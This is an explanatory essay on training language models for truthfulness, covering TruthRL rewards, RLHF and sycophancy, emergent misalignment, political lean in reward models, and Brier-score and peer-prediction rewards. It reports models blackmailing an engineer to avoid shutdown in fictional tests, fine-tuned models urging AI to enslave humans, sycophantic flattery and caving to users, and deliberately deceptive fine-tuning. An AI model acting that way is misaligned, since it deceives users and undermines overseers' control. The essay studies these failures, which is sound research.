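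A truthful model and a debunking model would answer differently when a popular belief is true. For example, a poppy-seed bagel can make you fail a drug test, though this sounds like an urban legend. The seeds can carry enough morphine and codeine to cause a positive result, and in 2023 the US Department of Defense warned service members to avoid them. A debunking model would tell a soldier not to worry. This kind of error would hardly lower its TruthfulQA score, because Lin and colleagues built the test from misconceptions.

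Debunkers are usually right, but they also make some false claims in the same style. The World Health Organization's tweet that COVID-19 was not airborne had the features such a model would associate with truth, including an official source and a firm denial of what many people feared.

Style is even less helpful when experts are divided. Card and Krueger write in the same academic style as Neumark and Wascher, who disagreed with them about how New Jersey's minimum wage increase affected employment. A model that had learned to answer like a careful economist would still have to choose between their conclusions.

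The arithmetic experiment suggests that fine-tuning for truthfulness might not carry over to contested questions. The first version of its training text resembles the internet's treatment of misconceptions, where the people who are right about blood types are mostly also right about the weather. Contested questions are probably more like the second version, in which different people are right about different subjects. When trained on that version, the network copied the speaker who had most in common with G and got the wrong answer. In the 2024 version of their paper, Joshi and colleagues limit their work to factual questions "where experts agree on what is truthful", which excludes most contested empirical questions.

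However, being right about uncertain questions seems to be partly a general trait. In forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, some people were consistently better than others at predicting political and economic events across many subjects, and most of the best forecasters remained well above average the next year. The best forecasters tended to think in percentages and revise them often. A model could in principle learn this persona too. But such people wrote very little of the text on the internet, and training a model on flat denials of myths would steer it toward a different kind of speaker.

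### How true facts can teach guessing

Changing a model's persona only changes which of its answers it gives. A developer may also want to teach the model facts it hasn't learned, but this can make it less truthful even if every fact is correct.

Suppose a model doesn't know when a small-town bridge opened, and the developer trains it to answer "1911". It may learn the date, but it also practices giving an exact year when it doesn't know the answer, and it can do the same for any other bridge. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the facts in a fine-tuning set were new to the model. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more new facts it eventually learned, the more often it got other questions wrong.

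*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on four sets of factual questions. Without access to a search engine, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 32.1% correctly and 53.1% wrongly on average, and said that it didn't know the rest. After being fine-tuned on the correct answers to training questions from one of the sets, it answered 24.8% correctly and 75.2% wrongly, and never said that it didn't know.

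The training may have taught the model to answer without working anything out, as well as to guess. The same kind of training, with search results included, cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 16.3%. But the model also stopped saying "I don't know", as one would expect after training on examples that always contain an answer.

The format of the training examples may also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught models the contents of Anthropic's constitution, either through documents like those in pretraining or through conversations containing the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the information better and made up less. The researchers suspect that a model trained on conversations may learn that the assistant is a character who makes things up when asked about this subject, rather than learning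 that the new information is true.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

The simplest remedy is to put "I don't know" into the fine-tuning examples. In a method called R-Tuning, the developer first finds out what the model doesn't know. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none of them was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. This reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced correct ones, from 32.1% to 19.9% without search. A model trained this way declined to answer 91.3% of the school mathematics problems the researchers gave it.

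Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, trains a model with rewards instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to each training question, and another model compares them with a reference answer. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

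A little arithmetic shows why the middle value matters. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Below that, the model does better to say that it doesn't know. In the more usual scheme, everything except a correct answer earns −1. Admitting ignorance is then as bad as being wrong, and even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making.

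The researchers trained the model under both schemes. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with search results for the model to read:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Admitted ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
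| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half. Its truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, TruthRL produced about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That would be a good trade for a medical chatbot, but not in a setting like a pub quiz, where wrong guesses carry no penalty.

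The model also seems to have learned *when* to admit ignorance. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it admitted ignorance 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models were wrong nearly every time. It had trained only on CRAG, but it also made fewer errors on the other three sets of questions and on the mathematics problems.

Without search results, however, TruthRL improved the model almost entirely by training it to decline to answer more often. Correct answers averaged 31.0%, slightly fewer than before, while wrong ones fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

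The reward for admitting ignorance determines how likely the model must be to be right before answering gives a higher expected reward. The threshold is 75% with a reward of 0.5 and 25% with a reward of −0.5. As expected, the model admitted ignorance more often and was wrong less often with the higher reward. It admitted ignorance on 33.7% of the questions and was wrong on 15.8% at 0.5, compared with 15.4% and 26.9% at −0.5.

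This scheme has no separate reward for a hedged answer, which is a problem for contested empirical questions. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 60% likely. The best reply would be "probably, but the evidence is mixed". However, asserting the claim flatly has an expected reward of 0.2 and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favors the flat assertion. TruthRL can therefore discourage a model from inventing a date, but it would train the same model to overstate its case on the minimum wage. It also needs a reference answer for every training question, and the developer would first have to write one for a question about the minimum wage.

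### When training on one thing changes another

Truthfulness training can spread too little, but fine-tuning can also spread much further than the developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model wrote insecure code, as they expected. But when asked about other things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selection of eight ordinary questions, it gave answers like this about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model also did worse on TruthfulQA. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

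The examples contained no opinions about humanity and no false statements about the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the experiment and notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when insecure code was written for an educational purpose. In the educational version, the assistant's code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to show a class what it looks like. The difference must therefore lie in what the examples imply about who would write the code. Somebody who slips insecure code into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, whereas a helpful teacher would write it on request.

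That fits the persona hypothesis well. So does a later study in which Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, car maintenance and other subjects. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that largely controlled the effect. Retraining the model on a few hundred good examples mostly reversed it. This is more encouraging for truthfulness training, because it suggests that training on true answers can restore a persona that training on false ones has displaced.

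*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favors a different explanation, in which narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training and the model returns to older habits. The two explanations are compatible, because the older habits may be those of other personas from pretraining. Under either explanation, training on a small set of examples can change a model's answers on subjects the examples don't cover.

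This problem would be acute for someone trying to build TruthGPT. The obvious training set would contain thousands of true answers that other chatbots avoid giving, such as answers about the physical differences between the sexes. Each answer might be accurate, but the model would also learn from which answers were chosen. On the internet, people who mostly write about awkward truths also write many awkward falsehoods. The model could end up imitating a provocateur and giving false answers to other questions, even if it answered the training questions correctly. Graham and colleagues' economics model is one sign of this, since it began making claims about race and IQ that its training never mentioned. Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025 may be another, though in that case xAI had changed the system prompt.

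### Training on reasons

If the model infers a speaker from its examples, the developer can try to give it more information about that speaker. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did roughly this, though they were training for good conduct rather than accuracy.

The aim was to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works for a company, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests.

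The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, reducing misbehavior only to 15%. They then used extra instructions to generate new replies to such dilemmas, in which the assistant explained its values as well as behaving well. They deleted the instructions before training on these replies. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with three times as much text.

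A set of examples that looked nothing like the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. The set was 28 times smaller, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. Training on dilemmas like the test had improved the test score without improving the model much elsewhere. Such training does harm if the developer relies on the score, because it hides the remaining problem.

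Joshi and colleagues' results look similar. Training on TruthfulQA answers produced a large gain on TruthfulQA and little or none on other misconceptions. Most of those answers give a verdict with no explanation. Training on examples that explain why a belief is wrong, and what evidence would have made it right, might generalize better. An explanation of why doctors stopped advising parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, for instance, would at least give the model an example of someone comparing a consensus with the studies behind it.

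This is a guess by analogy. Kutasov and colleagues tested conduct in dilemmas where Anthropic already knew which behavior it wanted, and they used only their own company's models. They also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. When researchers have tried to train separate aspects of truth-seeking, training one has done little to improve the others.

How well a model behaves can also depend on which character it is playing. Even before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as did Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model can evidently know a character's views well without always answering as that character. Truthfulness trained into the assistant may likewise weaken when a user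 asks the model to write as someone else.

Researchers at Anthropic disagree somewhat about how well this kind of training works in general. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the inner workings of the company's models and investigates their failures, so it sees many of the cases where training didn't carry over.

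Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invent training methods to reduce ten common faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one fault and tested its ideas in training runs of about 30 minutes. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

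These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. One benchmark they cite for deception, MASK, tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. This measures honesty, so a model that consistently treated a falsehood as true could pass. For truthfulness on contested questions, the agents would need a benchmark for which someone had already worked out the correct answers.

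Training on reasons also needs such a judge. The most important step in preparing Anthropic's advice examples was the last, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. For contested facts, Claude would have to rewrite each reply to fit the evidence. If it misjudged the evidence on the minimum wage, the new model would learn both the mistake and a thoughtful argument for it.

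## How human feedback shapes a model's stated views

People can often recognize a good answer even if they couldn't write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this, since raters only have to say which of two answers they prefer. But on contested empirical questions, raters may prefer an answer because it is accurate, or because it agrees with the user, sounds confident or fits their own politics.

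### From choices to rewards

Developers usually start with a model they have already fine-tuned on example answers. They collect many thousands of raters' choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the raters' choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *r* is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

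P(A over B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where sigmoid(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself.

A chatbot that pursued only a high score could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the formula for the chatbot that does best under this rule. In slightly different notation, it is

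π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(*r*(answer) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving the answer, and π is the trained model's. Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a user asks whether a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs, and the model can give only two answers. Answer A is that it probably would, and answer B is that it probably wouldn't. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns a gap of

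*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405 / 0.1), which is about 58. The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though only a modest majority of raters preferred it.

Training also amplifies smaller majorities. With the same β, the model gives A 88% of the time if 55% of raters prefer it, and 60% of the time if 51% do. Even if the starting model had given A only 20% of the time, a 60% majority would raise that to 94%. The formula doesn't depend on whether A is true, so training would amplify a misconception shared by 60% of raters in the same way.

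Shapira and his co-authors point out that the calculation assumes a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum, while real developers have limited comparisons and stop earlier. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single score per answer can explain everyone's choices, so it cannot distinguish a public split 60–40 from one undecided person who picks A 60% of the time. A real chatbot can give a third answer, such as a hedged one that most raters prefer to either. The result also depends heavily on β, and with β at 1 the chatbot would reproduce the raters' 60%.

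The 98% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real chatbot. But real models seem to sharpen in this way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, and less closely after later training.

### Why agreeing pays

If raters even slightly favor answers that agree with the user, RLHF can turn that preference into sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the main early evidence that raters do favor such answers. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer,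 an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

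"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, it paired a convincing answer that agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained why. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeable answer scored higher 95% of the time. This was a harsh test, because each agreeable answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure also partly reflects a reasonable preference for answers that explain something.

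Raters also seem to reward confidence. In a 2024 study, Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and found that crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. For contested questions, this is as harmful as flattery. "Probably, but the evidence is mixed" may be the most accurate answer to a question about the minimum wage, but raters may still prefer a firm "yes".

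### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

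OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was also what the new signal rewarded.

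### How much of this comes from raters?

More recent work suggests that the raters are less to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices. The researchers used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

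The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. "Contested" means there is substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
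| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual questions, raters favored agreement most when the user was right, as a developer would want. Raters' preferences also varied widely between datasets. Chatbot Arena records the votes of ordinary users who compare chatbots, while Community Alignment sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena users strongly favored agreement and Community Alignment participants slightly disfavored it. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

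Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, but optimization can greatly amplify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, excluding ties. That is close to the 60% majority that training turned into 98% in the minimum-wage example. The comparison is rough because the 59% averages many kinds of claims, including those where agreement was correct.

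Shapira and colleagues tested when optimizing for a reward model increases sycophancy. They took factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This may be why Sharma's team found that optimizing for Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

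A model may also be sycophantic before RLHF begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

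One test measured how often a model agreed with users who described their backgrounds and opinions before asking a question. A score of 50% would mean that it agreed as often as it disagreed. OLMo 3 scored 72% after pretraining, 80% after fine-tuning, 82% after preference training, and 94% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. So replacing human judgment with automatic checks doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy, at least on opinions that the checks don't cover.

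This is good evidence that raters aren't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out their influence. The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their makers used newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Larger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Raters' preferences could therefore have reached the small models indirectly, much as GPT-3.5's cautious non-answers on immigration reached models trained on its saved chats.

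*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and his co-authors derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, though they haven't trained a chatbot with it. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which users are wrong. That is easy when the question is about the capital of France, but when it is about the minimum wage, the developer needs the same truth standard that was missing before.

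### Whose opinions the tuned models matched

Raters may also pass on their own views, even when the user hasn't expressed any. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with the American public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then measured how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 groups, such as Catholics or people over 65. A score of 1 means an exact match.

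The base models' views were closest to those of moderates and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models with feedback training had moved toward the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The base model davinci scored 0.773 for similarity to conservatives and 0.774 for similarity to liberals, while the later text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.683 and 0.721.

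The tuned model resembled both conservatives and liberals less than davinci had. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups are divided. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which made it more uniform than actual Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as almost a caricature of liberals. The formula for RLHF would predict this result if raters had leaned moderately liberal.

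The shift matched OpenAI's description of the raters for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But the researchers stress that they cannot trace the shift to the raters, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its products. Feedback also doesn't always have such a large effect. AI21 Labs's tuned model stayed close to its base models, and even OpenAI's tuned model sided with conservatives on some subjects, such as religion. All of these models are now obsolete. Most of the questions concern opinions, not facts, so the study shows whose views the models expressed but doesn't show that they got anything wrong.

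### Training on truth and getting a political lean

If raters' tastes caused the shift, a reward model trained only on true and false statements should not have a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

One study measured the political lean of reward models using 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less, to promote innovation and growth. A reward model leans left if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

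They first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further, though the models also differed in training data and methods.

Then they trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections:

- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
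- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written

For each collection, they trained Pythia models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). Pythia is an open model whose pretraining data is public. They repeated each training run five times on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that larger chatbots agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German voting questionnaire.

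The lean varied a lot by topic. In the table, negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher, and positive numbers mean that right-leaning ones did. Each figure is the study's estimate of the general lean plus its adjustment for that topic. The columns use different reward scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
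|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both the ordinary reward models and those trained on truthfulness gave higher scores to right-leaning statements on taxation. On the death penalty, only the models trained on truthfulness did. Those models also leaned very slightly right on education and health care. They were almost neutral on the minimum wage, where the ordinary models gave clearly higher scores to left-leaning statements.

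Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.23, as on labor unions, means that the left-leaning statement would win about 56% of comparisons. That lean is small, but with β at 0.1, training could take a model that produces two such statements equally often and make it choose the left-leaning one about 91% of the time. Fulay and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with their reward models, so we don't know how much of the lean would reach its answers.

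### Four explanations

To check whether the collections contained political content, the researchers searched them for political keywords and reviewed the matches by hand. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed what they found before training the models behind the 11-of-12 result. A separate search of 1,000 examples from each collection with GPT-3.5 also found very little. These checks come close to ruling out explicit political content, though a keyword search can miss some.

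The other explanation they tested was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to score both lower. The researchers therefore trained a very simple classifier on each collection that recognizes only sequences of up to three words. On the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so style probably explains the lean there. On the other three collections it showed no consistent match, so simple word patterns are an unlikely cause, but the classifier couldn't have detected subtler features such as tone.

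The study could not rule out that the left-leaning bias came from associations learned in pretraining. A reward model starts as a language model, which has already learned what claims tend to appear together. If writers who are accurate about science also tend to be left-leaning, training the reward model to score accurate science higher could also raise its scores for left-leaning opinions. This would be an example of the persona hypothesis in a reward model. It would also fit the effect of model size, since larger models learn more such associations.

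Later studies make this more plausible. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question Fulay's team left open. It describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

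Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. The difference narrowed during training, but mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in another developer's models a large gap remained after more than 630,000. The machine-written facts in Fulay's study provided only about 2,000 pairs, so the values from pretraining could easily have survived. However, Christian's team measured words about achievement and relationships, and didn't test for a left-right lean.

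Base models can also lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found with OLMo 3. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado found that base models' policy recommendations leaned left too, but usually less than those of finished chatbots. The base models Santurkar tested are a partial exception. They were closest to moderates, but they were older and the test was different.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, that the goals developers train for, such as harmlessness, overlap with left-leaning principles. This might help account for the left-leaning bias of the ordinary reward models, but it is less convincing for a reward model that learned only from science questions.

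The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate, in which case a reward model that had learned to recognize truth would score them higher. The researchers checked that the statements had the intended leaning but not whether they were true. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for one side. A small model used to classify them gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative.

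Accuracy can't fully explain the lean, though that explanation would suit people who think Musk mistook accuracy for political correctness. Many of the statements, such as those on whether abortion should be legal, express values and are neither true nor false. If accuracy drove the lean, one would also expect it to be strongest on climate change, where the scientific evidence is clearest. But in the reward models trained on truthfulness, it was more than three times as strong on labor unions as on climate change.

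To test the accuracy explanation properly, researchers would have to separate factual claims from values, have people with different politics check the facts, and compare only pairs of statements that are equally well supported. If the lean disappeared, accuracy would explain most of it. Without such a test, a developer who finds a left lean in a reward model doesn't know how much of it to remove. Adding 0.05 to the score of every right-leaning statement would cancel the general lean in Fulay's models, but they would still favor the left on labor unions and would favor the right even more on the death penalty.

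## Rewarding accuracy without relying on raters' approval

A developer who distrusts raters' tastes can look for a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Researchers have scored models by comparing their answers with later events, other models' answers, and their own answers to related questions. They have also had models argue in front of a judge, and Yoshua Bengio's group has designed a system to estimate what the recorded evidence supports. Each method works for only some contested empirical questions.

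### Scoring forecasts against events

Suppose a model gives a probability *p* that unemployment will fall next month. A month later the developer records the outcome as 1 if it fell and 0 if it didn't, and charges the model

(*p* − outcome)²

This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a fall is 0.7, these are the possible costs:

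| Stated probability | Cost if it falls | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average penalty for answering *p* is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², so the honest answer, 0.7, has the lowest penalty. The remaining 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it.

The developer squares the difference between *p* and the outcome because an unsquared penalty would teach the model to sound certain about anything more likely than not. If a claim had a 70% chance of being true, the average unsquared penalty would be 0.42 for answering 0.7 but only 0.30 for answering 1.0.

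The Brier score also fixes a problem with TruthRL, whose rewards favor flatly asserting a claim that is only 60% likely to be true. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for a flat "yes". But the incentive is weak close to the true probability, since the penalty for saying 50% is 0.25, only 0.01 more than for the honest answer. A developer needs roughly 400 questions with known outcomes to distinguish such a small difference from luck.

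*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a model that researchers trained on questions about future events, with the Brier score as the reward. It improved more than models that learned from example answers, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. It became better calibrated and better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Fine-tuning on examples improved that distinction less and made calibration worse. Without such training, eight models had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, where lower is better, compared with 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the worst of the models.

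Later data can settle a forecast about unemployment, but not a dispute about what a minimum wage did to employment, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without it. Many historical questions, such as whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, have a true answer but no set date when people will learn it.

Forecasting sites get around this by asking a substitute question, such as whether a government agency will endorse the laboratory theory by a certain date. A model trained on such questions learns to predict what agencies will say, which is a different skill from working out where a virus came from. A developer could also ask the model what the next big review of minimum-wage studies will find, but the standard of truth would again be expert consensus, as it will stand in a few years.

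### Scoring models against one another

A developer who can't wait for an outcome can compare several models' answers. Economists developed a method called peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. It has four steps:

1. Several models answer the same question.
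2. Another model, which the researchers call the expert although it can be very small, estimates how likely one of these answers is. Call this the target answer.
3. The expert reads an answer from a different model, the source, and estimates the probability of the target answer again.
4. The source earns the change in the logarithm of that probability:

score = log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

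The source's score rises by log 2, or about 0.69, if reading its answer doubles the probability, and falls by the same amount if reading it halves the probability. The developer repeats this for every pair of models and never needs the correct answer.

An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what other models will say, because it gives the expert information about the world. An answer from a model that has solved a tricky problem can even help the expert guess where the others went wrong. A misleading answer makes the expert's guesses worse. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models start with the same assumptions about how their answers are related, universal honesty is an equilibrium, which means that no model can gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives the models higher rewards.

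To test this as a training method, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The questions came from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth of Llama's size. It worked better than training on an AI judge's direct ratings, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

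The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama that had never learned to deceive. Peer prediction therefore seems to restore accuracy that a model has lost but add little new accuracy, which makes it a method for honesty more than for truthfulness.

Surprisingly, peer prediction can work well with a weak expert. AI judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem without relying on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more points. With a strong expert, wrong answers can score higher on average than correct ones. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when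 it had 7 billion.

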